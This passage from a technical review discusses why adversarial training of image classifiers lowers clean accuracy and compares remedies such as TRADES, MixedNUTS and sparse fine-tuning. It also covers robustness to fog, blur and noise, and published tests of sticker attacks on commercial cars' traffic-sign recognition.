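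Human vision may be better evidence. People can usually still recognise an image after a change of eight brightness levels, so a robust classifier exists. Tsipras and colleagues respond that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because they cannot see the non-robust features. Human vision therefore shows that a classifier can be robust and about as accurate as a person, but the last few points of a network's clean accuracy might still depend on non-robust features.

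### Too few images

A robust and accurate classifier may exist but take far more data to learn. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes whose inputs are normally distributed around opposite means, θ and −θ. A simple way to learn a linear classifier is to multiply each training input by its label and use the average as the weights.

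Suppose there are 10,000 features, every entry of θ is 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. With one training example, each weight is typically wrong by about 5. On a new clean input these errors mostly cancel, so the classifier is right more than 99% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker can make them add up instead:

| Training examples | Average clean margin | Sum of absolute weights | Margin lost to an attack at ε = 0.5 |
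|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | about 40,700 | about 20,300 |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 10,100 | about 5,000 |

Both classifiers are accurate on clean inputs, but only the one trained on 100 examples usually withstands the attack. Schmidt and colleagues studied a version of this task where one example is enough for high clean accuracy, and proved that every learning method needs roughly ε²√d examples for robustness, up to a logarithmic factor. *Robust Alignment* extends the analysis and argues that a number of unlabelled examples proportional to √d can close the gap.

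How much extra data robustness requires depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed features that are always +1 or −1, where a classifier can undo a small attack by rounding each value to the nearer of the two. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, which may explain why robustness is easier to achieve on MNIST.

This account explains low robust accuracy better than it explains the fall in clean accuracy. In Schmidt and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 experiment, robust accuracy was about 50 percentage points lower on test images than on training images, while clean test accuracy was about 87%.

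Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that clean accuracy can also fall because even correctly labelled examples, such as the altered images in adversarial training, can make a model worse when there are too few of them.

Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃, and the only training example is the input (0, 0, 1) with the value 1. Many sets of weights fit this example. A learner that prefers the smallest weights chooses (0, 0, 1) and misses the effect of x₁. If we add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct value, 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The weight on x₁ is now closer to its true value of 1, but the weight on x₂ has risen to 0.5 when it should be 0.

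If x₁ and x₂ vary independently around zero with variances of 1 and 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. One more example, such as (1, 0, 0) with the value 1, would determine all three weights and remove the error. The true rule fits every example perfectly, so the harm comes from combining too little data with a learning method that favors small weights.

Yang and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 fit the explanation that adversarially trained networks lose clean accuracy because they generalise poorly. Their adversarially trained network had 99.8% clean accuracy and 93.5% robust accuracy on the training images, but only 83.5% and 43.5% on the test images. The standard network had 93.8% clean accuracy on the test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, raised the adversarially trained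 network's clean test accuracy to 85.2%.

Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between standard and robust training on CIFAR-10 narrowed as they increased the number of labelled training images. They also used a standard network to label 500,000 extra images. Combining standard and robust training with these images raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. A standard network trained with the same extra images reached 96.4% clean accuracy, so the gap narrowed from 7.9 points to 4.6. These results are good evidence that a shortage of data causes part of the loss, although the second experiment also changed the training objective.

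As Tsipras and colleagues added training data, the clean accuracy of robust training fell below that of standard training, while Raghunathan and colleagues saw the gap shrink with more data. Both results could be true at different dataset sizes. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues in which the gap for weak attacks first grows and then shrinks to zero as data is added. For attacks strong enough to change the true answer, a gap remains even with unlimited data.

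*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the main difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and that the amount of training data matters greatly. It mostly measures certified robust accuracy, which is a guaranteed lower bound on true robust accuracy.

### Too simple a classifier

More data will not help if the network cannot represent a classifier that is both robust and accurate. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives examples where simple classifiers face a trade-off that more complex ones avoid.

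Suppose each of 40,000 features equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. The sum of the features is on average 800 on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of about 200, so its sign is almost always right. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000. Nakkiran proved that no linear classifier can reliably withstand this attack. Rounding the features to +1 or −1 before adding them undoes the attack, but makes the classifier nonlinear.

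In another of Nakkiran's examples, one small feature gives the label directly, while extracting the label from the remaining features takes an enormous amount of computation. A standard classifier can read the small feature, but a robust classifier has to do the computation because an attacker can erase that feature. Robust classification can therefore require far more computation than standard classification, but Nakkiran chose the function to make this difference as large as possible, so the example doesn't show that the same happens with photographs.

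The evidence from real networks is mixed. Nakkiran cites earlier experiments by Mądry and colleagues in which larger networks were more robust, up to a point. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) finds that robustness tends to rise with model complexity for gradient-based attacks, but not for an attack that uses only class scores. The high robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 training images suggests that ordinary networks have enough capacity to fit those images, though fitting 50,000 images is easier than being robust on all new ones.

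Training may also fail to find a complex classifier that the network could represent. In a synthetic task from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), perfect robustness at large perturbation budgets required both simple and complex features, but adversarial training produced classifiers that were no better than guessing. A larger network would not necessarily help, because the difficulty is in finding good weights.

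### Budgets that change the true class

Adversarial training assumes that every image within the perturbation budget keeps its original label. If some of these images show another class, the model learns the wrong label for them. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) calls the resulting problem excessive invariance, meaning that the model's prediction stays the same when the true class changes. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

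This can happen because distances between pixel values do not match people's sense of similarity. Suppose a handwritten digit contains a white vertical stroke 20 pixels tall and two pixels wide. Shifting the stroke sideways by one pixel turns 20 pixels black and 20 white. This change has an ℓ2 length of √40 (about 6.3) but leaves the digit the same. Erasing nine white pixels that close a loop has a length of only 3 and could turn one digit into another. A budget large enough to allow the harmless shift therefore also allows the erasure.

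The paper tested this on MNIST by altering images so that people saw a different digit but the model's answer stayed the same. Judged against the labels people gave the altered images, the accuracy of adversarially trained and certified models could fall to the level of guessing. Yang and colleagues measured large distances between MNIST classes, but this does not rule out such attacks, because they measured only images in the dataset and an altered digit can lie between two of those.

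Excessive invariance can also arise without adversarial training. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that they could change the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's hidden activations. They attribute this partly to the cross-entropy loss, which does not require a network to use all the information about a class.

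It is less clear how much excessive invariance reduces clean accuracy at the usual CIFAR-10 and ImageNet budgets. Some attacks at 8/255 produce images that people misclassify, but probably only for a minority of images. Excessive invariance explains the steep fall in accuracy under excessive robust training better than it explains the smaller losses at modest budgets.

### Accuracy lost without gaining robustness

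Adversarial training may lose more clean accuracy than robustness requires. *Robust Alignment* trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 and identified images that the network classified correctly but that an attack of only 0.8/255 could make it misclassify. Reducing the perturbations for these images during training raised clean accuracy and barely changed robust accuracy, whereas doing the same for the other images made the network much less robust.

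The researchers suggest that full-strength attacks on images near the decision boundary act as noise, complicating the boundary without teaching the network anything useful. Their experiment shows that ordinary adversarial training can lose some clean accuracy for almost no gain in robustness, though the two may also conflict to some extent. It does not establish the researchers' explanation or show that all of the lost accuracy is recoverable.

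### An experiment to separate the accounts

Researchers could compare the explanations by training the same architecture with and without attacks on increasingly large sets of new, labelled photographs. They would repeat this with larger networks and several budgets, and ask people to label the attacked images. The accounts predict different results:

| Cause of the loss | Effect of much more data | Effect of a much larger network, given enough data | What people see in attacked images |
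|---|---|---|---|
| Only non-robust features contain some of the information | Gap remains | Gap remains | Original class |
| Too few training images | Gap disappears | Little further effect | Original class |
| Classifier too simple | Gap remains | Gap disappears | Original class |
| Budget changes the true class | Gap remains | Gap remains | Sometimes another class |

These predictions assume that training finds the best classifier the network can represent. If it doesn't, a gap might remain whichever of the four causes applies, so researchers would also need to vary the training method.

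Raghunathan and colleagues' results cover part of this experiment, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 labelled training images. With more data, a gap that narrows over that range could disappear or level off at two or three percentage points. Researchers could calculate the best possible clean and robust accuracy directly for artificial images from a known distribution, but the answer might not hold for photographs.

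## Which methods reduce the loss of clean accuracy?

Each explanation for the lost accuracy suggests a remedy. Developers can add images if robust training lacks data, use a larger network if the classifier is too simple, and shrink the perturbation budget if it is too large. Researchers have tried all three, and have also changed the training loss, combined networks and shielded parts of the image from attack. Nearly all of these methods raise clean accuracy in some experiment. But a developer can always recover clean accuracy by making the model less robust, so the harder task is to raise it without losing robust accuracy.

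### TRADES and its weight

Ordinary adversarial training fits a model only to attacked images, so the budget alone determines how strongly it favours robustness. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced TRADES, which adds a second control. The paper splits a model's error under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of images the model misclassifies without an attack. Boundary error is the share of images it classifies correctly but that are close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. A model with 84% clean accuracy and 43% robust accuracy has a natural error of 16% and a boundary error of 41%.

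The loss has one term for each part:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(p(x + δ) ‖ p(x))

Here p(x) is the model's list of class probabilities for image x, and L is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image. The KL divergence measures how far one list is from another and is zero when they match. PGD searches for the perturbation that makes this divergence largest, and the weight β sets how much the divergence contributes to the loss.

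Suppose one network gives a cat photograph a 90% probability of showing a cat rather than a dog, and an attack lowers this to 60%. A second network gives 70% before the attack and 60% after it.

| | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | Total at β = 0.2 | Total at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network (90%, then 60%) | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Second network (70%, then 60%) | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

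The first network has the lower training loss when the weight is small, and the second has the lower loss when it is large. But the second is no more confident of the right answer under attack, and its divergence is lower only because it is less confident about the unaltered photograph. A large weight can therefore reduce clean performance without improving the prediction under attack.

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of these two weights. With a weight of 2.0, the network had 81.92% clean accuracy and 41.50% accuracy under twenty-step PGD at 8/255. With a weight of 0.2, clean accuracy rose to 91.49%, but accuracy under the same attack fell to 3.31%. The second network still classified 62.74% of images correctly under attack at 1/255.

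TRADES does not clearly beat ordinary adversarial training. In *Robust Alignment*, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with TRADES had 85.35% clean accuracy and 51.88% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 87.49% and 50.96% for ordinary adversarial training. Hou and Liu cite earlier work in which ordinary adversarial training reached comparable trade-offs once the researchers adjusted its budget. TRADES is therefore mainly a convenient way to adjust the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

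### More images and larger networks

Extra images can raise both clean and robust accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues achieved this by adding 500,000 images labelled by a standard network, and they also show how to combine this approach with TRADES. For each extra image, the divergence term compares the robust network's prediction on the attacked version with the standard network's prediction on the unaltered one. Because the standard network's prediction is fixed, the robust network can't reduce this term by becoming less confident about the unaltered image, as the second network in the cat example did.

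Generated images can help when there aren't enough photographs, as they did for Wu and colleagues' smaller transformer. A larger network also helps. In *Robust Alignment*, replacing a ResNet-18 with a WideResNet-28-10 raised the clean accuracy of ordinary adversarial training from 82.92% to 87.49%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 50.96%. Hou and Liu also trained standard versions of these two networks, which scored 95.09% and 95.37%. Their robust versions scored 84.07% and 86.40%, so the larger network narrowed the gap from 11 points to 9. Hou and Liu note that the benefit tends to level off as networks grow wider.

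Longer training is less reliable without new images. Yang and colleagues' network was already very robust on its training images but not on test images, so it had little left to learn from more training on the same images.

Bartoldson and colleagues combined these factors in scaling laws, which are formulas that predict robust accuracy from network size, the amount of training data and the quality of the synthetic images. They found that earlier record-setting models had used more computation than their robustness required, and they used the laws to plan their own network, WideResNet-94-16.

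The same laws predict that robust accuracy at 8/255 will level off at about 90%, however large the network and dataset become. In a small experiment, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would also score about 90% on the attacked images, because some of these images no longer show their original class. Training a network to score higher would reward excessive invariance. The laws do not predict how far scaling can reduce the loss of clean accuracy.

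### Mixing a standard and a robust network

MixedNUTS, by Bai and colleagues, keeps two trained networks and combines their probabilities:

p(x) = (1 − α) p_std(x) + α p_rob(x)

An attacker can usually make the standard network give almost all its probability to one wrong class. The mixture is then right only if the robust network gives the true class a probability more than (1 − α)/α higher than it gives that wrong class. With α = 0.6, the required margin is 0.67.

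Suppose the robust network mistakes an unaltered image of a cat for a dog, with probabilities of 45% for cat and 50% for dog, while the standard network gives cat 95% and dog 5%. The mixture gives cat 65% and dog 32%, so the standard network corrects the mistake. Now suppose an attack makes the standard network give dog 100%. If the robust network gives cat 90% and dog 5%, the mixture still predicts cat, by 54% to 43%. If the robust network gives cat only 70% and dog 20%, the mixture predicts dog.

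Robust networks often have low confidence even when they are right, so simply averaging the two networks' outputs would leave many images vulnerable to attack. But robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. MixedNUTS exploits this difference with a nonlinear function that amplifies the robust network's confidence where it is already high. The function and the mixing weight have only three parameters in total, and the method doesn't retrain either network.

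Bai and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows both networks, the function and the mixing weight, and designed attacks on the combined output. Attacking only one network would have made the mixture look too robust. On CIFAR-100, combining a robust WideResNet-70-16 with a standard network raised clean accuracy by almost eight points and lowered robust accuracy by less than one. For CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the smallest gap Bunzel found between a robust model and the best standard model was 4.27 points, for MixedNUTS.

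The improvement requires running two large networks for every prediction. Mixing them may also make the gradient harder to read, because the gradient of the mixture's probability is a weighted average of the two networks' gradients and can include the standard network's noise. This matters most when the networks disagree and the mixture outputs the standard network's prediction, because a clear gradient map from the robust network alone would then explain a different prediction.

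### Removing small variations after training

MeanSparse, by Amini and colleagues, modifies a robust network after training. For each channel (one of the sets of features computed in a layer), it records the average of the activations and their usual spread. It then replaces activations close to the average with the average. For example, if the average is 2.0 and the threshold is 0.1, an activation of 2.05 becomes 2.0, while 2.3 stays the same. If an attack shifts this activation from 2.00 to 2.08, the shift has no effect on later layers.

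When Amini and colleagues applied MeanSparse to Bartoldson and colleagues' network, clean accuracy barely changed and accuracy under AutoAttack rose by about 1.6 points. However, a further attack recorded on RobustBench removed the whole gain. One possible reason is that the activations that MeanSparse replaces have a gradient of zero, which can hide useful directions from gradient-based attacks.

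### Smaller and varied budgets

The simplest way to lose less clean accuracy is to train against a weaker attacker. Hou and Liu trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at five budgets and tested each version with AutoAttack:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 95.37% | 25.18% | 2.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 94.67% | 85.66% | 73.62% | 44.23% | 7.42% |
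| 2/255 | 93.22% | 85.56% | 77.53% | 57.17% | 19.96% |
| 4/255 | 90.91% | 84.95% | 79.14% | 63.09% | 31.49% |
| 8/255 | 86.40% | 80.94% | 75.03% | 60.88% | 37.51% |

Training at 1/255 lost only 0.7 points of clean accuracy and made the network far more robust to attacks of that size. Training at 4/255 gave better results than training at 8/255 on clean images and at every attack size tested up to 4/255. The largest training budget was worth its loss of clean accuracy only against the strongest attacks. A developer who mainly wants readable gradients could choose an even smaller budget, since Aggarwal and colleagues obtained them at 1/255.

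Varying the perturbation budget during training trades some robustness for higher clean accuracy. With a ResNet-18, choosing the budget at random instead of always using 8/255 raised clean accuracy from 84.07% to 87.59% and lowered accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 43.10% to 39.21%.

Hou and Liu's method, the Threat Conditional Network, also trains on varied budgets, but it takes the budget as a second input. A small added network turns this number into a scale and a shift for each channel of the main network. One model can therefore behave like a standard network when the budget is set to zero and like a robust one when it is set to 8/255. It has only 4.6% more parameters than a plain ResNet-18.

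One WideResNet-28-10 version reached 94.19% clean accuracy, 82.62% at 2/255 and 48.27% at 8/255, but Hou and Liu told the network the size of the attack before each test. With the attack size set to zero, a ResNet-18 had 93.85% clean accuracy but only 11.68% at 8/255. With the size set to 8/255, it had 87.44% and 45.16%, both better than ordinary adversarial training. Someone using the network would have to guess the attack size, a problem Hou and Liu leave to future work.

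These tests used PGD with twenty steps. Hou and Liu also ran AutoAttack on a WideResNet-28-10 version of their network, which was trained slightly differently and had 94.56% clean accuracy. At 8/255, its accuracy fell from 46.63% under PGD to 24.47% under AutoAttack, while the ordinary robust network's fell only from 45.09% to 37.51%. Hou and Liu write that their network matches or surpasses ordinary adversarial training under every attack, but in their own results it does worse under AutoAttack at 2/255 and above. Much of its apparent robustness at larger budgets therefore seems to come from PGD being too weak a test.

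Teymourian and colleagues vary the size of the attack step to improve single-step training, which takes little compute. They found that a network trained with a fixed step can withstand single-step attacks of some sizes but fail against smaller ones, because it becomes robust only at the points the training attacks reached. Their method, SORA, chooses a random step for each pixel value and takes smaller steps when the loss surface is strongly curved. They report higher clean accuracy than earlier single-step methods. SORA also monitors perturbation alignment, which compares the network's gradients at two nearby points but does not measure whether people can recognise anything in them.

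### Protecting the object from training attacks

If adversarial training removes fragile but useful features, leaving the important part of each image unperturbed might help. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) mark the salient pixels of each training image, those that matter for recognising the object. They then compute the usual PGD perturbation and set it to zero at those pixels, so the network trains on images in which only the object's surroundings are perturbed.

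The marks can come from people or from another network. To make them automatically, Redgrave and Czajka took the gradient of an adversarially trained network and kept the smallest set of pixels that accounted for half of its total magnitude. They chose a robust network because its gradients are easier to interpret, but they did not measure the gradients of the networks that their method produced.

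They tested every network with AutoAttack, which could change all the pixels, and repeated each experiment five times. With a WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, the automatic marks raised clean accuracy from 83.85% to 86.07%. Under attack, accuracy rose slightly at 1/255, stayed about the same at 2/255, and fell from 45.52% to 36.50% at 8/255.

The gains were larger on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 200 bird species, where ordinary adversarial training did very badly. The table shows results for a ResNet-50. Friendly adversarial training, an earlier method, trains on the mildest perturbation that still changes the model's answer.

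| Training | Clean accuracy | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.72% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary adversarial | 34.63% | 22.19% | 4.59% |
| Protected, marks by people | 52.28% | 33.74% | 5.04% |
| Protected, automatic marks | 57.21% | 31.68% | 1.64% |
| Friendly adversarial | 53.19% | 35.26% | 5.60% |

Friendly adversarial training did slightly better than protecting the birds people had marked, without using any marks. Much of the benefit may therefore come from weakening the training attacks rather than from protecting the right pixels. PART, another earlier method, weakens the attack outside the important regions, which is roughly the opposite approach, yet it also raised clean accuracy on the bird images, to 46.68%. A comparison with marks of the same size in random places would help settle the question.

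The automatic marks sometimes covered objects near the bird, such as a hummingbird feeder, while the human marks covered only the bird. Leaving a feeder intact would let the network keep using it as evidence, which may partly explain the higher clean accuracy. Attacking everything except the bird could discourage the network from using the background, but Redgrave and Czajka did not test this.

Some researchers argue that small perturbation budgets matter most because people notice large perturbations. In a survey of 330 people, participants rarely noticed changes of 1/255 but recognised more than 80% of images perturbed by 8/255 as altered. This argument applies only where someone looks at the images before the system acts on them.

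### Smoother changes near the decision boundary

Other recent methods change how much a network's output differs between an unaltered image and its attacked version. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, found that attacks moved a robust network's logits less, on average, for images the network got wrong under attack than for those it got right. They conclude that training already makes the network respond too little to perturbations of the difficult images, and that the remaining problem is the position of the decision boundary.

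Wang and Liu's evidence also fits a simpler explanation. An image close to the boundary needs only a small change to cross it, so successful attacks could involve small changes regardless of what the network had learned. Standard networks showed the opposite pattern, but Wang and Liu tested those networks with random noise rather than an attack, so the two results are hard to compare.

One method adds a penalty that makes the logits change evenly along the path from the unaltered image to the attacked one. For example, if the logit of the true class falls from 4 to 1, it should be 2.5 halfway. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, adding the penalty to ordinary adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.20% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 48.00%. The largest gain in clean accuracy was on Tiny ImageNet, where the penalty raised one existing method's clean accuracy from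 46.54% to 49.74% and its accuracy under attack from 17.60% to 18.84%. But when added to MART, a method that gives extra weight to misclassified images, the penalty lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.5 points.

*Robust Alignment*, by some of the same researchers, combines a similar idea with the weaker attacks on images near the boundary. It makes two versions of each training image using ordinary changes such as cropping, attacks both, and blends the results. It then trains the network to make its prediction for the blend match the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked versions. With a ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 82.92% to 83.69% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%. With a WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy barely changed and robust accuracy rose by 0.8 points. "Alignment" here refers to changes in the input matching changes in the network's internal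 features, so these results don't show whether the network's gradients are easier to read.

### Updating fewer weights

Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, start from a transformer pretrained on ordinary images. They run adversarial training for one pass through the data and select the 5% of weights within the main layers that receive the largest gradients. They then adversarially train only those weights. The untouched weights are meant to preserve what the network learned before.

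The choice of weights matters a great deal. On CIFAR-10, updating the selected weights of a ViT-B transformer gave 82.55% clean accuracy, compared with 52.32% for the same share of weights chosen at random. Updating every weight gave 85.04%, and Wang, Ding and Wang acknowledge that their method usually has lower clean accuracy than full adversarial training. Accuracy under AutoAttack was similar, at 41.61% for the selective method and 41.16% for full training. The selective method has a clearer advantage over LoRA, which adapts large networks by training small added matrices and reached only 79.51% clean and 38.63% robust accuracy. The selective method also uses about 15% less peak memory than full training, but it doesn't reduce training time.

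### Better methods or more resources?

The table compares the newer methods with ordinary adversarial training at 8/255, using the same network and dataset in each row. All robust accuracies are for AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Network | Change in clean accuracy | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat Conditional Network | WideResNet-28-10 | +8.2 points | −13.0 points |
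| Protected salient regions, automatic marks | WideResNet-34 | +2.2 points | −9.0 points |
| *Robust Alignment* | ResNet-18 | +0.8 points | +1.2 points |
| Even change of logits | ResNet-18 | +0.3 points | +1.3 points |
| Sparse fine-tuning | ViT-B | −2.5 points | +0.5 points |

The main experiments behind these figures do not include attacks designed for each method, and none measures whether the gradients look sensible to people. Tailored attacks are most needed for the Threat Conditional Network, where switching from PGD to AutoAttack already made a large difference.

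Differences between baselines also make small improvements hard to judge. Three teams trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training at 8/255. Under AutoAttack, Redgrave and Czajka's network scored 28.40%, Hou and Liu's 31.29% and Wang and Liu's 46.74%. Redgrave and Czajka then improved their network by 8 points on clean images and 7 under attack, but it remained less accurate on both than Wang and Liu's baseline. Details such as the learning rate and when to stop training can therefore matter more than a new method.

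Of the changes that keep the data and network fixed, only the two methods that smooth the network's response improved both clean and robust accuracy in the table, by about one point each. Moving from a ResNet-18 to a WideResNet-28-10 improved both by more than four points. Adding Raghunathan and colleagues' extra images and changing the training objective raised clean accuracy by a similar amount and robust accuracy by much more. MixedNUTS is the strongest evidence that a better method can reduce the loss, because it recovers a lot of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 without new training, but it needs a second, more accurate network.

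More data and computation also improve standard networks, which is why Raghunathan and colleagues' standard network kept most of its lead over the robust one. A developer with a fixed budget for data and computing would still usually get higher accuracy on ordinary images from standard training.

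## What does adversarial training gain and cost in driving, robotics and medical imaging?

Adversarial training helps a deployed system if the disturbances the system meets resemble the training attacks and the task can tolerate lower accuracy on clean images. Most of the evidence on both points comes from recorded images and simulators. Researchers have also tested a small robot and attacked the sign recognition of commercial cars, but none of these studies followed an adversarially trained model in ordinary traffic or patient care.

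### Which disturbances fit within the budget?

Many everyday disturbances move pixel values much further than the eight levels that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows, as some simple examples show:

| Disturbance | Example | Change in a pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| Faint sensor noise | Random noise with a standard deviation of 2 levels | Almost always under 8 levels |
| Low contrast | Contrast falls by half, for a pixel 80 levels brighter than average | 40 levels |
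| Fog | The image blends with 30% light grey (220), for a pixel of 60 | 48 levels |
| Blur | Each pixel becomes the average of itself and two neighbours, at an edge between 50 and 200 | 50 levels |
| Sticker | A black sticker covers a white part of a sign | Up to 255 levels |

The usual ℓ2 budgets do not cover stickers either. A 20-by-20-pixel sticker that changes every value it covers by half the full range has an ℓ2 length of about 17, while the ImageNet models in the background tests had budgets of at most 5. To train against stickers, developers would need a threat model that limits the area of the change instead of its strength.

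A model may still work under a disturbance outside its budget. Random noise does less damage than an attack of the same size, and adversarial training changes the features a network uses, which can affect its response to disturbances of any size. Researchers therefore have to test robust models on foggy or blurred images.

To alter every pixel by a chosen amount, an attacker usually has to edit the digital image after it is recorded. Someone with access to a hospital's files could do this to a stored scan, but doing it in a car would require access to the vehicle's electronics. An attacker at the roadside can only change objects in the scene.

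### Noise, blur and fog

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compares standard and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10-C, which adds 15 kinds of computer-generated corruption to CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. The table shows accuracy on some of these corruptions, averaged over the five levels.

| Images | Standard | Adversarially trained | Difference in points |
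|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.26% | 87.25% | −9.0 |
| Glass blur | 56.77% | 80.17% | +23.4 |
| Shot noise | 67.73% | 82.75% | +15.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.73% | 82.13% | +9.4 |
| Motion blur | 80.79% | 80.45% | −0.3 |
| Snow | 85.05% | 82.58% | −2.5 |
| Contrast | 82.25% | 77.00% | −5.3 |
| Brightness | 94.93% | 87.05% | −7.9 |
| Fog | 89.97% | 72.63% | −17.3 |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.28% | 80.95% | +3.7 |

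The adversarially trained network was better on eight corruptions and worse on seven. On six of those seven, it was worse only because its clean accuracy was lower; the corruption lowered its accuracy by fewer points than it lowered the standard network's. The seventh, fog, lowered the standard network's accuracy by 6 points and the adversarially trained network's by nearly 15. Averaging over severities can also hide large failures. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adversarial training lowered accuracy on the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%.

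The robust network had higher average accuracy than the standard network but a worse mean corruption error. This measure divides a network's error on each corruption by the standard network's error and averages the ratios. The robust network scored 108, while the standard network scores 100 by definition. Fog and brightness account for much of the difference, because the standard network made few errors on them and the robust network made more than 2.5 times as many. A car that often drives in fog but has a low-noise camera would probably do better with the standard network.

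Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by the frequencies that make up an image. Any image is a sum of waves. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the picture, such as a sky that gets lighter towards the horizon, and high frequencies are fine detail, such as fur or grain. Noise contains more high frequencies than natural images do, while fog and contrast changes mostly alter low ones. If adversarial training makes a network ignore fine detail, the network should resist noise better but depend more on the gradual changes that fog disturbs.

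They tested this by adding one wave pattern at a time to the images, always with the same ℓ2 norm. The standard network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. When they added random noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

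*Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the same pattern in a WideResNet, where adversarial training improved robustness to high-frequency changes but reduced both clean accuracy and robustness to low-frequency changes. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) credits the original finding to Yin and colleagues and to a 2019 paper by Tsuzuku and Sato.

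Frequency doesn't explain everything, however. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, and its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.29% to 46.26%. Real fog also hides distant objects more than near ones, and a uniform change to a small image doesn't reproduce that effect. The study's ImageNet tests didn't include an adversarially trained network, although the earlier ImageNet-C results suggest that robust networks have no overall advantage on that dataset.

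AutoAugment, a learned mixture of ordinary image changes, protected against corruption better than adversarial training did in these tests. It raised average accuracy on corrupted images to 86.13%, accuracy in fog to 94.63% and clean accuracy slightly, to 96.93%. Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes, so the network was not trained on those corruptions.

The frequency results also suggest that robust gradients may look meaningful partly because they are smooth. Attacks on the adversarially trained network produced mostly low-frequency changes, with a mix of frequencies like that of natural images, while attacks on the standard network spread across all frequencies. Yin and colleagues point out that one method for visualising a network's features produces recognisable pictures partly because it searches among low frequencies. This explanation would also fit Ganz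 and colleagues' success with crude target gradients.

### Stickers on traffic signs

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks work on a wider range of cars. They used printed stickers to try to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from four car models from 2023 and 2024.

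The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers against publicly available sign detectors and then checked whether the same stickers fooled the cars. They tested 30 combinations of three attack methods, two detectors and five pairings of car and sign. They ran each combination three times at about 5 mph, in bright sun on an empty rooftop car park.

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in all three runs, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, and the other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar academic models. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, did not work on any of the cars.

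Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is a major reason. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it for one second, even if it then disappeared for a minute, and dropped it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of success at each, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because a single false detection is enough. With an independent 10% chance at each of the ten moments, that attack would succeed about 65% of the time.

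When Wang and colleagues accounted for this kind of memory in scoring existing attacks, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from about 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the model. But memory can't fully explain the results on the cars, because the only car without it resisted every attack on the stop sign and the car that two attacks fooled had it.

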